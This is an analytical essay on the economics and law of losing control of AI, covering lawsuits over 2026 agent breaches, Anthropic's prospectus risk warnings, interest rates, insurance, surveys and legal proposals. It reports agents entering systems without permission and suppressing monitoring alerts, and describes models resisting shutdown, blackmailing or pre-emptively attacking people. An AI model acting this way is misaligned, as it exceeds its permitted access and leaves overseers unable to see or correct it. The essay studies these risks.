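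Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June over alleged harm from ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). After the breaches, the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

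On 16 November, California filed what Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the first state lawsuit specifically about the attacks. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. This argument focuses on what people at the company decided, so it largely avoids the question of what an agent knows. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

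California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than half of the more than $500,000 OpenAI says it spends each day searching its records for past incidents. A court could count far more violations, for example by treating every misleading statement as a separate one. Even so, the state's other requests, for changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, would probably matter more. Civil penalties go to public funds, so California could win without Hugging Face receiving anything.

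The suit also tests whether a government will act against companies it depends on for money. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the paper, this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, which is mildly reassuring, but a state with elected officials and millions of other taxpayers is very different from the government funded by AI profits that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

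### The four conditions after the breaches

The agents violated other people's property rights. But when a burglar empties a baker's till, the baker still has a claim to the money, because police and courts will act on it. Property ends when nobody who can act on such a claim still recognises it. In these cases, the developers and AISI acknowledged that the systems belonged to others and worked with the owners they reached, though OpenAI was slow to contact Australia.

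The incidents did little damage to contracts or customers. GitHub, which hosted the software project in AISI's case, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, but it could still enforce them by removing the material. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The courts stayed open but were slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted a few days, and California sued more than four months after it began. That delay is normal for a dispute about money, and OpenAI is rich enough to pay for damage on this scale. But a lawsuit this slow would be useless against an attack that had to be stopped within hours. Security teams, automatic alerts and one sceptical maintainer stopped the attack. On the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, it was "bounded" at most, because people could end it.

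A similar breach elsewhere could do more lasting harm. In its complaint, California raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. A baker whose bank has lost its records may still have a valid legal claim but no practical way to prove or collect it. The agents have shown no sign of trying to destroy such institutions, but they have already entered government systems while looking for something else.

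People also need to see what agents are doing before they can correct it. According to the complaint described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents learned to do this reliably, a breach like the one at Medicare could leave nobody to sue, because neither the owner nor the developer would know that it had happened.

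## What prospectuses, asset prices, insurers and surveys show

Developers, investors and insurers could all lose money if people lose control of AI, so their legal documents and the prices they accept might show how likely they think a loss of control is.

### Anthropic's warning to its shareholders

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission and describe what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and announced the same day that it planned to list on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). The filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of about 250 pages for risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from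 runaway AI*.

Many of the risks are ordinary, such as losing key staff or a large customer. But Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act largely on its own. It wrote that models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to keep running.

Other warnings concern Anthropic's ability to notice such behaviour. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude models write a growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic told investors that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

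The number of pages is weak evidence of danger, because shareholders can sue a company that left out an important risk, which gives its lawyers good reason to list everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. But Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. I find the admissions about monitoring more informative than the sentence about humanity, because they partly describe what Anthropic has already seen in its own models.

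Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any AI developer could damage the industry's reputation and lead to strict regulation. Its shareholders therefore have some reason to want safer rivals, an incentive that the earlier models of competition between companies left out. But this incentive depends on customers and regulators who can still react, so it applies only to accidents that people survive and can correct.

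Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and to slow down only if the rest of the industry agrees. Chief executive Dario Amodei made a stronger promise on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of human control. Investors will learn which description is accurate only when a delay would cost Anthropic a lot of money.

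### The flotation

In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. The wording in Anthropic's prospectus did not deter many buyers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold about 980 million at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

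Trading began on 19 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the share price reached $114.99 that day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts its closing value at about $1.75 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. The last three values in the table are that closing value scaled by later share prices from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path* (2026) and the German investor report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

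| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| 25 November (low) | $73.85 | about $1.3 trillion |
| 30 November (close) | $106.45 | about $1.9 trillion |
| 3 December (close) | $121.04 | about $2.2 trillion |

Counting only shares already issued gives lower values, about $1.1 trillion at the offer price and $1.6 trillion on 3 December.

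Anthropic's share price rose by 64 per cent in the eight days after 25 November. The chance of keeping control of AI is unlikely to have changed nearly as much in that time. After the close on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 index, and JPMorgan estimated that index funds would have to buy more than $12 billion of the shares. Those funds buy whatever is in the index, regardless of what their managers think about AI safety. The shares then fell overnight on a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) likewise describes investors worried about whether spending on data centres would pay off.

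Public shareholders also have little influence over how Anthropic handles the risks. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders therefore own part of the company but have almost no say in its decisions. Unlike in a loss of control to AI, other people hold the power, and the shareholders agreed to the terms.

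### OpenAI's notice about money

Several years earlier, OpenAI advised investors on a web page about its structure to view an investment in its profit-making arm "in the spirit of a donation". One reason was that it may be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", meaning a world where AI matches people at most work.

The notice doesn't specify what might happen to money. People might need less of it because machines make most things almost free, or they might still need it but find that nobody accepts it. An investor could welcome the first possibility and fear the second. OpenAI went on to raise many billions of dollars, probably from people who gave most weight to futures in which money still works. OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did, and The Korea Times described OpenAI as the industry's next major listing.

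### Futures in which nobody can collect

A share is worth what its owner expects to collect from it. Suppose a share will be worth $150 next year if people keep control of AI and nothing if they lose it. Ignoring interest, an investor who puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent would pay $135. Another investor might see no danger but expect the company to be a bit less profitable and the share to be worth $135. Both would pay the same price despite having very different views on safety.

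A company's share price can even rise as the danger grows. Suppose a modest AI system would make the share worth $100 if humans keep control, and has a 1 per cent chance of ending that control. A more powerful system would make the share worth $300 but has a 20 per cent chance. If the share is worth nothing once control is lost, its expected value is $99 with the first system and $240 with the second. The price should therefore rise if investors learn that the company is building the second.

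An investor who fears that AI will kill everyone also gains nothing by selling Anthropic's shares and buying something else. Mowshowitz notes that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. The same is true of cash, government debt and shares in other companies. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may even have a reason to buy Anthropic's shares, because they could pay well just when wages fall.

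High share prices are also consistent with an outcome in which legal forms persist but people no longer decide anything. Investors might pay a great deal for shares if they expected to keep collecting dividends in such a world.

Insurance against the catastrophe itself would be no more informative. A policy that paid a million dollars after an irreversible loss of control would be worthless, because no court would be left to make the insurer pay. A prediction-market bet that humans will go extinct would be worthless for the same reason.

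In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky partly solved this problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky, the pessimist, $100 immediately, so that he could spend it before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet works like a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so fear of catastrophe might also show up in interest rates.

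### The interest-rate test

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this idea in a 2023 essay and a later working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect to be much richer, because an extra dollar will mean less to them later. If either belief became common, lenders would demand more interest and borrowers would be willing to pay it. In its simplest form, the test is

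r = ρ + h + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience, h is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and g is the growth of consumption. γ, which plays the same role as in Jones's model, measures how much people dislike uneven consumption.

With ρ = 1%, h = 2%, γ = 1 and g = 2%, the real rate is 5 per cent. Suppose a baker is deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year. She has a 98 per cent chance of being alive to collect. With γ = 1, each dollar will be worth about 2 per cent less to her because she will be 2 per cent richer, and she discounts it another 1 per cent because she is impatient. So she needs 1.01 × 1.02 / 0.98 ≈ 1.051 dollars back, a return of about 5.1 per cent. The formula gives 5 per cent because it adds the three effects and ignores the small remainder.

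If people expected consumption to grow by 30 per cent a year, the formula would give a rate of 31 per cent even with no risk of catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argued in 2023 that low long-term rates were evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about thirty years.

They supported the growth part of the formula with data from several countries, where long-term real rates tended to be higher before faster growth. Other research supports the part about survival. Baranov and Kohler (2018) found that when AIDS treatment became available in Malawi, people living near it saved more and spent more on their children's education. Joel Slemrod's *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) found that Americans saved less when the Doomsday Clock, scientists' public estimate of nuclear danger, stood closer to midnight. The evidence from Malawi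 is much stronger, because many things besides nuclear fear affect a whole country's saving.

### How much risk a bond market could hide

The test is better at detecting explosive growth than a moderate risk of catastrophe. The table shows how much a given total risk, spread evenly over thirty years, would add to the interest rate.

| Chance of catastrophe within 30 years | Added to the real rate, in percentage points |
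|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. If every lender agreed and expected any such catastrophe to happen within thirty years, real interest rates would be less than one percentage point higher.

Ordinary forces move rates by more than that. The real yield on thirty-year American government bonds was below zero in late 2021 and around 2.5 per cent for much of 2025. The Federal Reserve's response to inflation probably explains much of the rise. AI companies also push rates up by borrowing for data centres, so AI could raise rates without anyone fearing a catastrophe. Anthropic alone had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal.

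No one knows what the rate would be without the risk, either. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2% and no chance of catastrophe, the formula gives 3 per cent, which is above the 2025 yield. If the formula were taken literally, a yield of 2.5 per cent would imply that the chance of catastrophe was minus 0.5 per cent a year. At least one of the assumed values must be wrong, and an error of half a percentage point is larger than the whole effect of a 10 per cent risk.

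Fear of poverty lowers real interest rates, whereas fear of death raises them. Suppose savers see a 1 per cent chance each year that AI will cut their consumption by four-fifths while their bonds still pay. With γ = 1, a dollar would be worth five times as much to them after such a loss, so they would want to save more now. This lowers the real rate by about 4 percentage points, while a 1 per cent yearly chance of death raises it by 1. Robert Barro used the same reasoning in 2006 to explain why safe interest rates had been so low in the twentieth century.

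If people could survive but have their bonds seized, lenders want extra interest, just as they do for the risk of death, because the bonds would pay nothing after the seizure. Gradual disempowerment could therefore lower interest rates if people expect to lose their wages and raise them if they expect to lose their property, so a low rate does not rule out either expectation.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined changes in American bond yields, rather than their level, around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors expected slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance less likely. They did not find that the falls came from people saving more because of greater uncertainty about consumption.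 I wouldn't put much weight on the result, because there were few major releases and other news also moves bond markets.

Another objection is that a few well-informed investors may be unable to correct a wrong rate, because the market for American government debt is worth tens of trillions of dollars. Someone who bets that rates will rise makes money only if other people come to share that fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. Most households that expect the world to end also can't borrow at the government's rate.

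### What insurers refuse to cover

Some insurers have been pulling back from covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion was especially broad, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

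Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes claims arising from generative AI from a business's general liability cover, including those for injury, property damage and defamation. A bakery with that exclusion might have to pay its own legal costs if its chatbot gave a customer false information about nuts.

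The main difficulty for insurers is that many customers can suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 bakeries, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000 through an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and the total will rarely be far from $10 million. If the bakeries all use the same AI model and its errors would affect all of them together, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but an insurer with $50 million in reserve could cover the claims in the first case and not a $1 billion loss in the second.

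This explains the exclusions even if insurers don't believe that AI will escape human control. They commonly exclude war and nuclear accidents too, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act partly because private insurers offered too little cover for reactors. Insurers can price small, separate mistakes by AI, and some have begun to cover them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly.

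Anthropic said in its filing that a catastrophic incident might cost more than any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, could cover. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may be unable to get some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the flotation, so it could pay for damage that would bankrupt most firms. But an accident that killed 100,000 people, valued at the $10 million per life that American agencies use, would cost $1 trillion, which even one of the richest AI companies could not pay in full.

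The lack of cover is evidence only about large accidents that courts survive, since no premium could reflect an irreversible loss of control.

### Asking researchers and forecasters

Surveys don't depend on anyone being paid after the catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had published at leading AI conferences, and about 15 per cent of those invited responded. Different groups received different versions of the question about extinction.

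In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. They wrote forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. Participants were recruited rather than randomly sampled, so the tournament has no comparable response rate.

| Who answered | What the question asked | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
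| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of the same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The second median is higher than the first, which is inconsistent because losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome. The researchers who answered the second version may have taken the danger more seriously because the question described a cause. These medians are better evidence that many researchers see a real risk than of how large that risk is.

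Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The low response rate limits what can be inferred about the field. If 15 per cent of those invited respond and 40 per cent of respondents hold that view, the respondents who hold it are only 6 per cent of those invited. The views of the other 85 per cent could make the true share much higher or lower than 40 per cent.

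The superforecasters did badly on AI despite their strong forecasting records. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This suggests that the superforecasters' low figure for extinction may partly reflect an expectation of slow AI progress. They could still be right about extinction, which depends on much more than mathematical ability.

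AI experts may not know the arguments either. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025, and only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist shutdown. But 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Economists have more often answered questions about growth and jobs. The University of Chicago's Clark Center, for example, asked its panel of economists about AI's effects on growth and on skilled workers' earnings. Those questions assume that the economy remains recognisable.

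None of these questions is about whether property, contracts or courts would survive. The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers a world where everyone is dead, one where people live without rights, and possibly one where they own shares but decide nothing. Grace and colleagues did ask about inequality, and 71 per cent of respondents said that AI making it worse deserved substantial or extreme concern. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 82 per cent of respondents said that general AI developed by private companies should be publicly owned, but this concerns who should own the technology while people can still choose.

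A survey on this subject would need to ask about each outcome separately. It could ask how likely it is that people will be alive in 2100, that a court would still enforce a baker's title to her bakery, and that people could overrule the AI systems running the economy. Someone might reasonably answer 95, 80 and 40 per cent. That person's answers to the existing questions would mainly show either optimism about extinction or pessimism about disempowerment, depending on how the person read one phrase.

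## Proposed legal arrangements for a continuing market economy

A court's ruling that a baker owns her bakery protects her only if someone can make the losing side obey it. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to keep such rulings enforceable as AI systems grow stronger, from property rights for AI systems to compulsory insurance for their developers. Nearly all of these proposals depend on people still being able to punish an AI system or take charge of it, so they could help people keep control but would not work without it.

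### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from today's law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off, and police and courts will back the company. A capable system that foresees this has a reason to strike first against the company and everyone who might help it. People can foresee this too, so they have a reason to act quickly.

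Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently removing people's power to interfere.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
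|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. People therefore get more by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if both held back. Salib and Goldstein accept that different payoffs would produce a milder game, and chose these partly because they make the game hardest to solve.

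Threatening the AI with penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would benefit the AI only by making people worse off, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right later. A contract between the two sides not to attack each other couldn't be enforced after a successful attack, because no court would be left to hear the case.

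Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue because people could otherwise threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

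### How repeated trade changes the game

Suppose each bargain is worth 3 to each side. That is trivial next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001. If V is the total value of all future trade to each side, the game becomes:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
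| **People trade** | 0, 5,000 | V, V |

When V is above 5,000, a side that expects the other to trade does best by trading. But a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, so war remains a possible equilibrium. If p is the chance that the other side will trade, trading is worth pV and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is better if

p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

Each side has to be about 91 per cent sure that the other will cooperate if V is 5,100, but only 17 per cent sure if V is 10,000. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than an attack before two suspicious parties can rely on it, and Salib and Goldstein expect that it will be. They would also grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because giving up some profit then would show that people meant to cooperate.

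Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they think would only raise the number of bargains needed. But for a sufficiently impatient party, no number of bargains is enough. With a discount factor of δ between bargains, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides strike a bargain every day, this requires an annual discount factor above about 0.80, which is not very demanding, but if they strike only one a year, it must be above 0.9994, which few investors would meet.

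The result depends on how many years of trade an attack is worth, and the payoffs are only illustrative. An AI system that expects a 25 per cent chance each year of being replaced by a newer model would fail even the easier test. This is a good argument for protecting AI systems from destruction if people want them to value future trade.

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of "moderate" power, which might win a war with people but would risk a lot by starting one. A stronger system that could win easily and needed nothing from people would have no reason to keep trading. How long people stay useful to an AI depends partly on which resource it lacks. An AI short of computer chips may hire people for work that would otherwise tie up chips, but one short of energy competes with people for something they need to live, and its best option may be to seize the power stations.

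Peace could also leave people with very little. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both gain from a peaceful deal that divides the fifth a war would destroy. But if the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it expects 72 per cent from war and people expect 8. Both would then still prefer a peace that gave people only 9 per cent.

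### Whether rights would speed up the loss of ownership

AI systems that own property could use it to buy computers, weapons or political influence until they no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk but argue that rights cannot make war more likely in their model, because a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway. Rights could make a later war worse, but only if the AI used its wealth to become so strong that it neither feared people nor needed them.

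To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI system could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to record how it used its computers. Courts would base penalties on how much closer a breach had brought the AI to being ungovernable, even if it had hurt nobody yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. People could add defences such as an off switch, which makes an attack riskier even if it works only some of the time.

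This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a violent takeover, although its first step assumes that an AI without rights will attack. It is much weaker on ownership, because an AI system could obey all of these duties and still come to own most capital by saving more than people do, as in the earlier dilution example. A tax or a cap on AI wealth could prevent that, but Salib and Goldstein point out that an extreme tax would destroy the benefits of trade that the rights are meant to create.

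They also consider whether granting rights would be irreversible. They think people would unite to withdraw the rights if an AI system did something frightening. That seems plausible after an attempted takeover, but a slow shift in ownership might never include an event that frightened people, and by the time they objected, many of them could depend on AI-owned companies for their income. An AI system can also rely less on rights that are easy to withdraw, so rights firm enough to keep the peace are hard to take back.

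In an earlier draft, Salib and Goldstein wrote that the "first-best solution" was to delay powerful AI agents until people could make them reliably safe. They proposed AI rights instead because they doubted that a ban would work worldwide.

### Markets under democratic correction

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue more broadly that markets, with elected governments to correct their failures, are the best way to manage even the far future. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industry but did not foresee the welfare state. They think even very capable AI planners might not replace markets, because people reveal much of what they want only when they face real prices. Democracies can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Voters can correct mistakes without knowing the best policy, because they can see when things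 are going badly and remove the government.

Goldstein and Salib also use selectorate theory, which explains government spending by how many supporters a leader needs. Suppose a country has 100 citizens and a budget of 100. A leader who needs ten supporters can pay each of them 10. A leader who needs 51 can pay each only about 2, so he does better by funding a public service worth 5 to each citizen.

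On gradual disempowerment, Goldstein and Salib expect that if AI takes most jobs, a majority of voters will demand redistribution, which would let people remain customers and perhaps become owners of AI systems. They reject the comparison with oil states because the typical oil state owns the oil and needs few citizens to extract it. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would need their taxes, and the citizens could threaten to stop production.

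That threat works only if the owners can switch their systems off. Elections matter only if police, soldiers and officials, human or artificial, obey the winner. A leader who could stay in power with loyal AI systems alone would need only the few people who controlled them, and selectorate theory predicts that he would reward those few. The theory explains well why democratic leaders serve the public, but it doesn't show that leaders with AI soldiers would remain democratic.

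Goldstein and Salib answer that AI systems might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth, so a leader could not assume they would be loyal. This might restrain the leader, but the concessions would go to the AI systems. They also argue that permanently locking in one set of values would require a "dominant institution" that no rival could challenge, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make such an institution harder to create. This is a strong reason to protect these checks while people still can.

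Copying poses a further problem for elections. If each copy of an AI system had a vote, anyone who could run 60 million copies would win every election in a country of 50 million voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AI systems that act for a particular person, limiting copying, or capping the AI share of the total vote. Even a low cap might not be enough, because AI systems with 10 per cent of the vote could overturn any human majority smaller than about 56 to 44 if they voted together.

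### AI systems that nobody owns

A government can't tax an AI system's owner if it can't find them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated newsletter that gathers stories, charges subscribers and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would continue to operate. An owner might also hide on purpose, or an AI system might create another one without instructions from anybody. American company law already leaves a small gap that could let a company continue without owners. A model law for limited liability companies dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days, but this rule is not mandatory.

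Ownerless businesses could drive out owned ones by avoiding tax. If two tax-filing services each make a profit of 100, but one pays 25 in tax and the other pays none, the untaxed service can cut its prices by a total of 25 and still keep as much as its competitor. People harmed by an ownerless system would also have nobody to sue.

If investigators can trace an AI system to its creator, Fagan would give it to the creator under the principle of accession, which also gives a calf to the owner of the cow. This rewards people for creating useful systems and makes clear who is responsible for them. If investigators can't trace a system, and it runs on a private server, the server's user could become its owner. If it runs in the cloud, Fagan would usually give it to the first person who gets past its encryption and takes custody of it, much as a hunter owns a wild animal he catches. A government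 or charity could pay a bounty when capturing a system costs more than the system is worth. For example, if capture costs $50,000 and the system is worth $20,000, the bounty would have to exceed $30,000.

These rules could tempt people to release an AI system anonymously and then "capture" it for the bounty, or to break into another company's system, erase its ownership records and claim it. A public waiting period, in which earlier owners could come forward, would reduce the second problem.

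Fagan also explains that making an AI system its own legal owner wouldn't solve the problem, because the system could hide its income in untraceable copies, just as a person could. This is a serious difficulty for Salib and Goldstein's plan, since a court can't fine an AI for breaking its duties if it can't find the AI's money. Capture works only against systems that people can overpower, so it would probably succeed with an abandoned newsletter but not with a superintelligence that could defend itself.

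### Making companies pay before a disaster

An AI developer may be unable to pay for the harm its systems cause, even when everyone knows who owns them. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers of dangerous systems be liable for the harm they cause even if nobody can prove carelessness. Courts would also add punitive damages when a compensable accident reveals the risk of one too severe to compensate.

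Suppose an AI failure causes $10 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same conduct had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $100 million, so the developer would pay $110 million in total. This would give the developer a financial reason to prevent the larger disaster, even though no court could collect $1 trillion after it happened.

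Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay has good reason to inspect a system before release and charge more for a careless design. But many insurers are already trying to exclude AI claims. If nobody sold the required cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, unless the government created a pool like the one for nuclear reactors.

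The proposal works only if smaller accidents come first and courts can estimate very small probabilities. A tenfold error in the estimate changes the payment roughly tenfold. In the example, if the true chance were one in 1,000, the right payment would be about $1 billion. If the first serious accident is an irreversible loss of control, nobody pays anything. Still, this is the most practical of the proposals for the next few years, because it relies on courts and companies that already exist.

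### AI systems that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when their owner or a government official tells them to. They worry about AI "henchmen" that would carry out crimes without the conscience or fear of prison that might stop a human subordinate. They think legislators could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Salib and Goldstein would go further and let courts take money or freedoms from an agent that broke the law.

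Law-following, if it worked, could restrain a system too strong to punish, which no other proposal here could do. In Thompson's sanctions game, the AI buys the zinc only because people would punish theft, but a law-following AI would buy it even if they could not. Such systems could also ease Weingast's dilemma, since a government that relied on them could not use them to seize a bakery illegally.

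Developers can't yet reliably build agents that respect the law. Some agents in the 2026 incidents recognised that they were probably entering systems without permission and carried on. Researchers would also have to show that this respect would last as an agent became more capable.

An AI agent that follows the law would enforce bad laws as well as good ones. If such agents had existed when Zimbabwe changed its constitution to stop farmers from challenging land seizures in court, they might have helped carry out the seizures. People would therefore have to keep control of how laws are made. Human judges would also need the final say on what laws mean, because a clever agent could otherwise obey every rule while choosing the interpretation that suited it.

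### What strict controls could cost

Most of these proposals require officials to register AI systems, inspect them or monitor the systems' use of computers. Such controls could damage the market economy they are supposed to protect. If complying with a licence costs $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends all of it. The large developer may welcome the rule because it keeps rivals out. Officials who can inspect every data centre could leak trade secrets or threaten to withdraw a critic's licence. Investors who expect this will invest less, as they do when they fear expropriation.

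The American airline industry shows how long this kind of damage can last. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and approved none of them. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, new airlines entered and competition returned, though passengers never got back the money they had overpaid. The board closed at the end of 1984.

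Much longer restrictions would have far greater drawbacks. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years. A pause that long would have to prevent most of that change, and they worry that it would require illiberal bans.

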